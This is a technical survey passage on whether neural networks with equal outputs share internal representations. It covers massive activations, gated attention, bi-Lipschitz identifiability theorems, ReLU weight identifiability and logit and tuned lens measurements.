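For the task y = 6x, the sum of the squared weights is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, and 13 for 2 and 3. The minimum is 12, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6. Minimizing this sum therefore determines the weights except for their shared sign.

The same happens in larger networks. Braun and colleagues proved that all solutions with the smallest total squared weights have the form

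W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ

where the columns of R are perpendicular and have length 1. Because RᵀR is the identity matrix, R disappears from the dot products of the hidden vectors, which are the entries of XᵀVSVᵀX (X is the matrix of inputs). The training data therefore determine the hidden geometry up to a rotation or reflection, the same kind of agreement that RMSNorm gives for final embeddings.

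Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also determines the geometry of the hidden vectors. Noise in W₂ causes larger errors when the hidden vectors are long, and noise in W₁ causes larger errors when W₂ is large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error is a constant plus a multiple of |W₁X|² + |W₂|², where |·|² is the sum of squared entries. All solutions that minimize this quantity have the same dot products between hidden vectors.

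The two preferences generally lead to different geometries, though they are guaranteed to agree if the input entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two networks that compute the same function but satisfy different preferences can therefore have hidden layers that differ by more than a rotation, even if each network's geometry is uniquely determined.

Neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data determines the geometry of the hidden layer. With noisy inputs, the expected error depends only on the product W₂W₁. In general, a criterion that depends only on the function a network computes gives the same score to every network that computes that function, so distinguishing between their hidden layers requires a criterion that involves the weights or the hidden vectors.

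Braun and colleagues then tested networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed the weights of one network until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. The outputs could still differ, because the probabilities could change. But they also altered the similarities between the images' hidden activations while preserving the outputs exactly, using changes such as duplicating neurons or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. When they added noise to the weights, the networks with these extra neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals, as in the linear case.

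These results do not transfer directly to the residual stream. Choosing Q freely would require a separate change of coordinates at each layer, which skip connections with nonlinear blocks largely prevent. Duplicated or unused neurons change the inside of an MLP but not what it adds to the stream.

Preferences play the same role here. In the a² example, the write-and-erase network needs nonzero output weights where the plain network has zeros, so weight decay favors the plain network even though the outputs are equal. A later section reports how weight decay affects the stability of attention heads.

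The training method can affect a network's internal representations even when the output is the same. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that output the same single image, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary process and others by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Their internal representations differ greatly. A single image is a much simpler output than a distribution over texts, so this comparison is more an illustration than evidence about language models.

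### Massive activations in trained language models

Trained language models also write large values into the residual stream and remove them before the output. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries of the stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values in a layer were this large for a short text. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The largest was over 2,000, while the median size was about 0.2. These values appeared in layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrank in the last of the model's 32 layers.

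Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations to individual blocks. When attention and MLP blocks are counted separately, block 4 of Llama 2 7B writes the large values and block 62 adds values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 writes them and blocks 70 and 72 remove them. The blocks in between change the affected coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the values appear in a single jump in the second layer.

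The writing step closely resembles the a² example. In Llama 2 7B, the responsible MLP outputs approximately λ(s·u)² in each affected coordinate, where u is the normalized stream, s is a direction that these coordinates share and λ is a large number. The MLP produces a massive activation only for tokens whose stream points along s. Almost every token in the vocabulary meets this condition when it comes first in the text.

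Unlike the a² term, massive activations carry little information about the text. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their average values in LLaMA2-7B, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) on a set of Wikipedia articles stayed at 5.47, so the model hardly depends on how these values vary. It does depend on them being present, because the perplexity became infinite when they were set to zero.

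Massive activations mainly affect attention. Much of the attention from later tokens goes to the tokens with massive activations, which add nearly the same vector to the attention output at each later position, like a constant term. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with an explicit constant term in its attention blocks. It performed as well as the standard version and did not develop massive activations. This was early evidence, from one small model, that similar performance does not require them.

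### Training without massive activations

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in much larger models. These models multiply the output of each attention head by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token's normalized stream. A head can then reduce its output without attending to an uninformative token.

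The compared models had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate reduced the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 1,053 to 94. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity also improved, from 6.026 to 5.761.

The gate added 201 million parameters. A simpler gate with one number per head added only 1.6 million and had nearly the same effect, with a largest activation of 98 and a perplexity of 5.792, so the extra parameters cannot explain most of the change. In the model without a gate, the MLP in layer 6 wrote the large values, which then remained in the residual stream. In the gated model, the largest values grew gradually with depth.

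These models do not have equal outputs, since their average losses differ by about 0.045. Sun, Canziani and colleagues provide closer comparisons. They trained a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, mostly on 100 billion tokens, and changed one part of the setup at a time.

| Change to the standard setup | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| One gate per attention head | 10.1 | 186 |
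| One gate per channel | 10.0 | 202 |
| Normalized block outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| Training loss only from token positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 |

The gated models had almost the same perplexity as the standard model, but their largest activations were about 20 times smaller. Gates change the architecture, but the model trained only on later positions had the standard architecture and the same perplexity, and its largest activation was 10 times larger than the standard model's. Similar performance therefore doesn't determine the size of these values, even for a fixed architecture. However, these models were compared at similar loss, which doesn't imply equal outputs.

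Removing weight decay tripled the largest activation, which fits the idea that a penalty on weights makes blocks less likely to write large values that later blocks have to erase. But removing it also made the model slightly worse, so the larger activations may partly reflect less successful training.

How much massive activations affect a comparison of two models depends on which tokens are compared, because most tokens do not have them. They dominate the stream vector at the first token, but with causal attention that vector depends only on the token itself, so it is the same in every text that starts with that token. Two models that differ greatly in their massive activations could therefore have similar streams in a comparison that leaves out the first token and punctuation. Leaving out those tokens doesn't guarantee agreement, however, because massive activations also change the attention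 weights of other tokens.

Gates also do not always remove the pattern completely. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine ordinary attention layers with layers that use less computation and store earlier text in a fixed-size memory, in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*. Large values build up just before an ordinary attention layer and largely disappear after it, so they can be written to the stream and erased several times. Gates on the ordinary attention layers made these values much smaller, but a weak version of the pattern remained. The pattern also appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 models that already have such gates.

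Su and colleagues compared five designs for the more efficient layers at two model sizes. In at least 99.4% of cases, the peak in the run of efficient layers came directly before the ordinary attention layer. When they trained models with the ordinary layer at a different depth, the peak moved with it. Separately trained models can therefore share a feature of their intermediate layers because of their architecture, even though nothing forces their outputs to be equal.

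## Theorems that extend identifiability to earlier layers

The write-and-erase example shows that two networks with equal outputs can have intermediate layers that no linear map connects. A theorem about earlier layers therefore needs a further assumption. Nelson and colleagues assume that the later layers barely change the distances between vectors. Older work assumes that two networks have equal outputs on a continuous range of inputs, and concludes that even their weights agree.

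### Later layers that preserve distances

Suppose we cut a network in two at the layer we want to study. The first part maps an input x to that layer's vector z(x), and the second part, the decoder φ, maps z(x) to the output.

Nelson and colleagues require the decoder to be smooth and injective, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same output. It must also be locally bi-Lipschitz. Around every vector z, all sufficiently close vectors w must satisfy

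|z − w|/(1 + L) ≤ |φ(z) − φ(w)| ≤ (1 + L)|z − w|

With L = 0 the decoder preserves short distances exactly, and with L = 1 it can stretch or shrink them by at most a factor of two. Finally, the vectors z(x) must fill a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

If two networks meet these conditions and produce exactly the same outputs, there is a rigid map R such that, for almost every input,

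|z′(x) − R(z(x))| ≤ c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

Δ is the diameter of the region (the largest distance between two of its vectors), and c_D is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions D. In the terms of the first section, the layer is near-identifiable up to a rigid map, with error ε equal to the right side of the inequality.

The theorem suits autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a small middle layer. If training minimizes the squared error, each input has one best output, so two perfectly trained networks have identical outputs. This also holds for masked autoencoders, which receive only part of the input. Their best output is the average of all possible completions, so the theorem doesn't require them to reconstruct the input perfectly.

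### The proof

Because φ(z(x)) = φ′(z′(x)), we can get from the first network's vector to the second's by running the first decoder forward and the second one backward:

z′(x) = T(z(x)), with T = φ′⁻¹ ∘ φ

Each step stretches or shrinks short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)².

On a convex set, this limit also holds for long distances, because we can divide the segment between two vectors into short pieces, apply T to each piece and add up the lengths. The same argument for the inverse of T limits how much T can shorten a distance. The argument fails on other shapes. For example, straightening a thin half-ring with a radius of 10 and a width of 0.2 changes short distances by about 1%, but moves its ends from 20 apart to 31 apart.

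No distance in the region exceeds Δ, so T changes every distance by at most

((1 + L)² − 1)Δ = (2L + L²)Δ

Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä proved in 2001 that such a near-isometry is within c_D √(2L + L²) Δ of an exact isometry, a map that preserves all distances. Every isometry of Euclidean space is a rigid map, which completes the proof.

The square root appears because a point can move much farther than its distances to other points change. For example, if a point lies midway between two others that are 1 apart, moving it 0.1 at right angles to the line between them changes its distance to each by only about 0.01.

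Nelson and colleagues also show how to remove most of the remaining freedom. They rescale each network's vectors to have equal variance in all directions, then use independent component analysis to find the least Gaussian axes. If this search has a clear optimum, the two networks' vectors agree up to the order and signs of their entries, with an error of Kε + K′ε² for constants K and K′.

### How small L has to be

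If both networks' vectors fill balls of diameter Δ, shifting one ball onto the other gives an error of at most Δ. The theorem improves on this bound only if c_D √(2L + L²) is below 1.

Nelson and colleagues give a recursive formula for c_D and the value c_3 ≈ 18.8. The formula implies that c_D² > 7.9 × 5^(D−1) − 2, a lower bound that grows about fivefold with each added dimension. The table shows the effect on L.

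| Dimensions | c_D | L must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.076 |
| 2 | more than 6.1 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | more than 3,900 | 0.00000003 |

Even in three dimensions, the decoder must change short distances by no more than about 0.14%. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the diameter, L would have to be below 0.000014. For a residual stream with 4,096 entries, c_D² has more than 2,800 digits, so the bound gives no information about any realistic model.

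The constant comes from a worst-case proof, so actual disagreements can be much smaller. Suppose one decoder multiplies its input by 1.1 and the other divides it by 1.1, so L = 0.1. The second network's vectors are then 1.21 times as long as the first's. For a ball, the best rigid map leaves an error of about 0.1Δ, while the theorem's bound in three dimensions is 8.6Δ. Nelson and colleagues also mention another approximation theorem, which bounds the average error instead of the largest one.

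They acknowledge that L is hard to measure in practice. They argue that weight decay, normalization and residual connections push networks toward dynamical isometry, where a small change to a layer's vector causes a change of the same size in the output. If the two sizes agree to within a fraction δ, their formula gives L = 2δ/(1 − δ). The threshold of 0.0014 would require agreement to within 0.07%, which is much stricter than a general tendency toward isometry.

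### A test with autoencoders

Nelson and colleagues tested the predicted trend on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained pairs of autoencoders that compressed each image to two numbers. All weight matrices were orthogonal, so only the activation function could distort distances. They used a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a leak α instead of setting them to zero. The decoder applied it three times, so 1 + L is at most 1/α³.

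They used six values of α between 0 and 1, with 10 pairs for each, and discarded 11 of the 60 pairs because of poor reconstruction. For the rest, they estimated L from the decoder's response to small changes at 1,000 points. They then found the rigid map that best aligned the two networks' middle layers. The average error after alignment decreased as L decreased, roughly along the curve a√(L + L²) + b with fitted constants a and b. Repeating the experiment with separate autoencoders for each digit gave the same pattern.

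The agreement was good even where L was small and reconstruction was poor, which supports the claim that the theorem doesn't require accurate reconstruction. The agreement also held outside the range where the theorem guarantees it. With α = 0.9, the limit on the decoder ensures only that L is at most 0.37, far above the threshold of 0.013 for two dimensions.

However, changing α also changes how nonlinear the network is. At α = 1 the autoencoder is linear, and the best solution projects each image onto the plane that captures the most variation. Two runs can then differ only by a rotation or reflection within that plane, which follows from ordinary linear algebra. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of preserving distances from the effect of being nearly linear. Because of the constants a and b, it also tests only the shape of the curve, not the size of the bound.

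### Applying the theorem to a transformer

An MNIST decoder maps two numbers to 784 pixel values, so it can bend a flat plane into a curved sheet without changing lengths along the sheet. The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer, so a map between layers cannot bend space this way. If a map between spaces of equal dimension nearly preserves all distances, the approximation theorem implies that the map is close to rigid. Layer ℓ would then be nearly a rotated copy of the final embedding, so the theorem covers only layers whose representation changes little in the rest of the network.

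Under the theorem, a change of scale also counts as distortion. Doubling the whole stream leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged, but the original and the doubled copy cannot both have a small L. We can avoid this problem by first rescaling both sets of vectors to the same scale.

Attention causes a more basic problem because later blocks also read the stream at earlier positions, so the output is not a function of x_ℓ at one position alone. The decoder's input must therefore combine the vectors at all positions, which gives about 4.1 million dimensions for a text of 1,000 tokens with d = 4,096. Its output must then include the final embeddings at all positions, because no smooth map from 4.1 million dimensions to 4,096 is injective on a full-dimensional region. The resulting rigid map could also mix vectors from different positions, which is weaker agreement than one rotation applied at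 each position.

Texts also produce separate points instead of a convex region. There are finitely many texts up to any given length, so each text's vector has a neighborhood that contains no other text's vector. A condition on sufficiently close vectors therefore doesn't constrain the distances between texts. The proof still works if we require the bi-Lipschitz inequality for every pair of texts, since the approximation theorem also applies to finite sets. Any two texts must then be about as far apart at layer ℓ as in the output.

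The final normalization violates the injectivity condition. RMSNorm sends x_L and 2x_L to the same vector, and all its outputs lie on a sphere with d − 1 dimensions. No continuous map from a full-dimensional region of d-dimensional space to such a sphere is injective, so maps from earlier layers to the normalized output aren't injective either. On a finite set of texts the map can be injective, but it sends two texts whose stream vectors differ mainly in length to nearly the same output, which makes L very large.

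The write-and-erase example is consistent with the theorem because its decoder has an L of about 1.4, which makes the bound too weak to exclude the example.

### A gap in the argument for GPT models

For GPT models, Nelson and colleagues take the final embedding as the output. But equal probabilities determine the final embedding only up to an invertible matrix A, so

φ(z(x)) = A φ′(z′(x))

The appendix then applies the theorem directly, although the theorem's proof assumes φ(z(x)) = φ′(z′(x)), which omits the matrix A. With A included, the map between the two networks is T = φ′⁻¹ ∘ A⁻¹ ∘ φ, so T contains any distortion that A causes.

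The three-token example from the section on output distributions shows that the step fails as written. If the layer is the final embedding itself, both decoders are the identity and L = 0, so the theorem would give an exact rigid map. But the two models' embeddings differ by the map (u, v) → (u − v/2, v/2), which is not rigid because it changes an angle of 45 degrees to 90 degrees.

One repair is to use the logits as the output, after shifting them to average zero for each text. Two models with equal probabilities have equal shifted logits, so the proof works without changes. The decoder now includes the unembedding matrix, so L must be large enough to account for how unevenly that matrix stretches different directions. This can be a severe restriction for a model such as GPT-2 Small, whose logits do not span all 768 dimensions, because no finite L is large enough if the stream varies in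 the missing directions.

If the model ends with an RMSNorm and its gains are removed, A becomes an orthogonal matrix B, under the conditions given earlier. An orthogonal matrix preserves distances, so T again changes them by a factor of at most (1 + L)². But the RMSNorm also prevents the decoder from being injective on a full-dimensional region. In models without final normalization, such as the modified GPT-2 models of Baroni and colleagues, the decoder can be injective on such a region, but A need not be orthogonal.

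Stating the condition for pairs of texts avoids this conflict. Suppose that B is orthogonal and that, in both models, any two texts are as far apart at layer ℓ as their normalized final embeddings, up to a factor of 1 + L. Then the distances between texts at layer ℓ agree across the two models up to a factor of (1 + L)², and the rest of the proof follows. This is a valid theorem about transformers, but its premise is that layer ℓ already has almost the same geometry as the final embedding, which equal outputs do not imply.

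### Functions that determine their weights

A different approach is to prove that two networks with equal outputs have the same weights, up to simple changes such as reordering neurons. Every layer then agrees up to those changes, which is a much closer match than agreement up to an arbitrary linear map.

Charles Fefferman proved the classic result of this kind in 1994 for fully connected networks with the tanh activation function. *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2019) restates its conditions. No weight or bias may be zero, no two biases in a layer may have the same absolute value, and certain ratios of weights may not equal simple fractions. Only a set of measure zero violates these conditions. For all other networks, the function the network computes determines its weights up to reordering neurons and flipping signs.

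Fefferman's theorem also determines the number of layers and their widths, which the linear identifiability theorem does not determine. Fefferman could prove more because the theorem assumes that the network's output is known for every real input vector. In the proof, Fefferman extends the network's function to complex inputs, where tanh becomes infinite at certain points, and recovers the network's structure from the positions of these points.

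The result depends strongly on the activation function. Vlačić and Bölcskei consider a clipped ReLU, ρ(v), which equals v between 0 and 1 and is constant outside that range. It satisfies

ρ(v) − ½ρ(2v) − ½ρ(2v − 1) = 0

for every v. Three different neurons can therefore cancel exactly, and networks of different depths can all output zero. Yet the same paper constructs activation functions arbitrarily close to this one for which the function does determine the weights, as long as no two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases. A tiny change in the activation function can thus decide whether the weights are identifiable.

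### ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within regions of its input space, and its slope changes at the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off. The positions of these boundaries reveal the weights. However, reordering neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, and neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Theorems about ReLU networks therefore identify weights only up to reordering and positive rescaling.

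Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, proved that if two networks of the same architecture agree on a part of the input space, and the weights and chosen inputs satisfy a certain condition, then the networks have equivalent weights and so agree everywhere. The proof identifies the weights one layer at a time.

It was long unclear which ReLU architectures have weights that can be identified from the function the network computes. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, settled the question for nearly all of them. If the input and every hidden layer have at least two dimensions, there is an open set of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling of the hidden neurons. An open set contains a small ball around each of its points, so these weights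 are not isolated exceptions. The number of independent ways to vary the function is then the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For example, a network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output has 661 parameters and 621 independent ways to vary the function.

The theorem does not establish how large the open set is. Grillo and Montúfar also constructed an open set of networks whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute it. A network can therefore be non-identifiable without having unnecessary neurons.

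For one kind of network, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe all the exceptions. These networks have two hidden layers, and the first has at least two neurons but no more neurons than there are inputs. Apart from a set of measure zero, the weights are identifiable unless the second hidden layer has one of these sign patterns:

- A neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never activates.
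- A neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off and acts linearly.
- Every neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, while its other weights and its bias are negative.

The last pattern hides where the first-layer neuron switches on. For every number v,

ReLU(ReLU(v) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(v + 1) − 2)

The two networks have equal outputs, but their inner activations can differ. For v = −2 both activations are 0, while for v = −0.5 the first network's is 0 and the second's is 0.5. No function can recover the second network's activation from the first's, because the first's is 0 in both cases.

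Such patterns are rare among random weights in wide layers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' formulas give an identifiable share of weight space between 99.0% and 99.5% for networks with 10 neurons in each hidden layer, and between 37.5% and 76.6% for networks with two. Trained weights are not random, so these shares do not give the probability that training produces an identifiable network.

### Identifiable pairs of layers in a network that is not identifiable

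For deep networks with polynomial activation functions, one can check identifiability by examining two neighboring layers at a time. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this fails for ReLU networks. They construct three successive hidden layers such that layers 1 and 2 together are identifiable, and so are layers 2 and 3, but all three together are not.

A version with one neuron per layer illustrates the mechanism. The layers compute

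h_1 = ReLU(x), h_2 = ReLU(1 − h_1), h_3 = ReLU(2 − h_2)

If we study layers 2 and 3 alone, h_1 can be any number. For example, h_1 = −5 gives h_2 = 6 and h_3 = 0, so we can observe the third layer switching off. In the full network, h_1 is never negative, so h_2 stays between 0 and 1 and h_3 stays between 1 and 2. The third layer therefore never switches off and acts as a linear function.

With several neurons, we can then multiply the third layer's weights and biases by an invertible matrix close to the identity and undo this in the next layer. The outputs stay the same, but the third layer's vectors are multiplied by that matrix, so in this example a linear map still connects the two versions of the layer. The weights are not identifiable up to reordering and rescaling, but the representation remains identifiable up to a larger class of maps.

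The example matters for the residual-stream argument because how much each layer can vary depends on which vectors the earlier layers produce. A proof that works backward from the output one block at a time would also have to track those vectors.

### Symmetry as a consequence of identifiable weights

When a network's weights are identifiable, properties of its output can imply similar properties in every layer. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for symmetries. Suppose that mirroring a network's input image always mirrors its output. We can then build a second network that computes the same function by mirroring the first layer's incoming weights and the last layer's outgoing weights, because the two mirrorings cancel.

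If the weights are identifiable, corresponding layers of the two networks differ only by a simple change, such as reordering neurons. The second network's hidden layers produce the same activations for an image as the first network's produce for its mirror image. Mirroring the input must therefore reorder the activations in every hidden layer, possibly with some sign changes.

Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, using a penalty that encouraged this symmetry in the output. They tested how well a linear map could predict the first hidden layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. In autoencoders, the median relative error was 0.029 with tanh and 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In image classifiers, it was 0.077 with tanh and 0.19 with GELU.

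They explain the difference with the identity σ(v) − σ(−v) = v, which holds for both ReLU and GELU. Because of this identity, two neurons with opposite incoming weights can together pass a number through the layer unchanged, so the layer can respect the symmetry without reordering its neurons. The GELU autoencoder had learned many such pairs, and its error fell to 0.11 after the next linear layer, which can combine the two neurons in each pair.

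This is evidence that training can lead to the special weights that identifiability theorems exclude. Those weights may be a negligible share of all possible weights, but they help with tasks such as copying the input. A residual network already has skip connections for copying, so training may favor those weights less there.

### Why these theorems do not cover language models

Skip connections create new ways to compute the same function. For example, a network might have two blocks, one that adds F(x) to its input x and one that always adds zero. The output is x_2 = x_0 + F(x_0) in either order, but x_1 is x_0 + F(x_0) if the F block comes first and x_0 if it comes second. Shahverdi and colleagues note that skip connections reduce identifiability because setting a block to zero changes the network's effective depth. Their theory does not cover such networks.

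A theorem could exclude blocks that are exactly zero, as Fefferman excluded zero weights. But there is no general theorem of this kind for attention, even without skip connections. According to Shahverdi and colleagues, identifiability is established for deep single-head attention networks without softmax but remains an open question with softmax.

The inputs are another obstacle. Weight theorems for ReLU networks rely on knowing where the function bends as the input changes continuously. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens receives only 50,000 different token embeddings, and its behavior between them never affects a prediction. Each model also learns its own embedding table, whereas the theorems assume that both networks receive the same input vectors.

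Longer texts provide many more combinations, so this does not prove that the weights are unidentifiable. The results for finite sets of inputs are weaker. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues describe theorems that identify a ReLU network from finitely many inputs, but only among networks with similar weights. Two independently trained models usually start from very different weights, so these theorems do not apply to them. Grillo and Montúfar report that researchers only partly understand how many independent ways there are to vary the function, even for networks with one hidden layer and binary inputs.

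Finally, trained models have only approximately equal outputs, and functions that are close together need not come from similar weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a sequence of networks whose outputs approach zero for every input, while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit, even though the zero function itself needs no large weights. Similarly, replacing the clipped ReLU with one of Vlačić and Bölcskei's nearby activation functions turns networks that all output exactly zero into networks with very small outputs. Their weights are then identifiable in theory, but networks with completely different structures still produce almost equal outputs.

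### Induction from the input

A proof can also start at the input and show, layer by layer, that a property holds up to the final features. For example, if every layer is invertible, so is the whole network.

Extending identifiability backward from the final features to earlier layers is harder. Suppose the final features of two networks are related by a matrix A, and their last layers ψ and ψ′ are invertible. The features one layer earlier are then related by the map ψ⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ ψ′, which need not be linear. For example, if both last layers apply a leaky ReLU to each entry and A is a rotation by 45 degrees, the map is only piecewise linear.

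### Networks with readouts at intermediate layers

Some networks make predictions at intermediate layers as well, for example so that they can stop early on easy inputs. Suppose layer ℓ has its own unembeddings g_ℓ(y) and produces the probabilities

p_ℓ(y | x) = exp(f_ℓ(x)·g_ℓ(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f_ℓ(x)·g_ℓ(y′))

where f_ℓ(x) is the normalized stream at that layer. This has the same form as the final prediction, so the linear identifiability theorem applies to it. If the probabilities at layer ℓ of one model equal those at layer m of another, and both readouts satisfy the diversity condition, then

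f_ℓ(x) = A f′_m(x)

for some invertible matrix A. The two layers need not be at the same depth, and the theorem doesn't restrict the blocks before or after them.

This is the most direct way to extend identifiability to earlier layers, but it requires an additional premise for each layer, because equal final outputs do not guarantee equal intermediate readouts. In the write-and-erase example, a readout between the two blocks would usually give different probabilities in the two networks. If the readout ignored the entry that contains the extra term, the probabilities could agree, but the diversity condition would fail.

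Training both readouts on the same data does not guarantee equality either. Nelson and colleagues' result for perfectly trained models requires a network that can produce the best possible embedding for every input. An early readout uses only a few blocks, so it may have to trade accuracy on some texts for accuracy on others. Two models can make different trade-offs and still have the same average loss.

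Suppose a model's readouts at layer ℓ and at the final layer use the same unembeddings and give the same probabilities for every text x. Under the diversity condition, f_ℓ(x) must equal the final embedding. If both readouts also use RMSNorm with the same gains, the blocks after layer ℓ can together change only the length of the residual stream at the position being read out.

The layers between two readouts are no more constrained than before. One block can add a term to the residual stream after the first readout, and a later block can remove it before the next, without changing any predictions.

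## How close to linear the path from a middle layer to the output is

The blocks after layer ℓ would constrain that layer most strongly if together they acted as a single invertible matrix M, so that x_L = M x_ℓ for every text. Suppose the later blocks of a second model act as M′ in the same way. If the final streams satisfy x_L = B x′_L, then

x_ℓ = M⁻¹BM′ x′_ℓ

and layer ℓ inherits linear identifiability exactly. Real blocks are nonlinear, so each model has an error term, x_L = M x_ℓ + e(x), and the equation becomes

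x_ℓ = M⁻¹(BM′ x′_ℓ + B e′(x) − e(x))

The errors measure how much the two models can differ at layer ℓ when their outputs are equal. M⁻¹ enlarges these errors in every direction that M shrinks. Researchers can estimate M and e(x) from a single network, and all the evidence in this section comes from within single networks.

A case with one number per text shows how linear the path has to be. Suppose two models have the same final number, and in each model the best linear prediction from the middle number explains a share R² of the final number's variance. Correlations behave like cosines of angles, so each middle number lies at an angle θ from the final one, with cos²θ = R². The two middle numbers can lie on opposite sides of the final one, 2θ apart, and their correlation can then be as low as

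cos 2θ = 2R² − 1

This minimum is 0.9 for R² = 0.95, 0.5 for R² = 0.75, and zero for R² = 0.5, where the middle numbers can be unrelated. This measurement would detect the write-and-erase network with k = 10, whose R² for the second entry is only 0.036.

### Reading predictions from middle layers

Most of the relevant tools come from research on how a model arrives at its prediction. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe each layer as a small update to a running guess at the next token. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads this guess by applying the final normalization and the unembedding directly to a middle layer:

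logit of token y at layer ℓ = Norm(x_ℓ)·g(y)

This in effect assumes that the later blocks add nothing, so M is the identity matrix. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approached the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer.

The logit lens works less well on other models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they compared each token's average probability under the logit lens with its average probability in the model's output. At most layers, the two distributions differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

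Such failures are compatible with a linear path, because M could be linear but far from the identity. The tuned lens therefore fits a matrix T_ℓ and a constant vector t_ℓ for each layer and reads the prediction from T_ℓx_ℓ + t_ℓ. The vector represents the average of the later contributions, and the matrix corrects for differences in how layers represent the same information. Belrose and colleagues tested this on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The tuned lens consistently had lower perplexity than the logit lens, and a map fitted for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss in performance.

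The tuned lens minimizes the KL divergence from the model's output. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that two sets of embeddings are linearly related. Even a tuned lens that closely matches the model's output would therefore not prove that x_L is nearly a linear function of x_ℓ.

*Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression to predict the stream's vector at a later layer from its vector at an earlier one, fitting on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences and testing on 3,000. For predictions of the final layer from an early one in a 48-layer GPT-2 model, the top token matched the model's own in 28% to 45% of cases and was among the model's ten most likely tokens in 62% to 82%. Until layer 44, these predictions matched the model's top token more often than the logit lens did, by over 20 percentage points.

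Ordinary training does not require a model's prediction to improve at every layer. Wang, Wei and Li (2026), in *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks*, proved that a residual network can always approach its target without the error increasing at any layer, because a block that cannot reduce the error can output zero. But the usual loss measures only the last layer's error, so the error can rise at earlier layers, as it does in the write-and-erase network. Wang and colleagues propose training with a loss on every layer's output, computed through one shared readout.

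### Recent measurements

Tuned lenses on newer models show large changes between the early layers and the output. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) studied GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B and found that later layers replace about 60% to 80% of the top guesses from early layers. Many of the early guesses are common tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions.

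Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, trained separate readouts at three depths of Mistral 7B. Each readout is a normalization layer followed by a linear map to the vocabulary. The table gives the share of tokens for which the readout's top prediction matched the full model's. Each block combines attention and an MLP, and the blocks are numbered from 0 to 31.

| Readout after block | Untrained readout | Trained readout |
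|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

Even with four blocks left, the trained readout agreed with the model on only about half of the tokens. This is partly because these readouts were trained on only about 8,000 tokens. With 866,000 tokens and longer training, agreement ranged from 35% to 53% across three models.

In GPT-2 Small, predictions improve mostly in the later layers. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports that the accuracy of the top prediction rises by about 1 to 2 percentage points per layer early in the network and by 5 to 6 points per layer in layers 7 to 9 (of layers 0 to 11). Both the logit lens and the tuned lens show this pattern.

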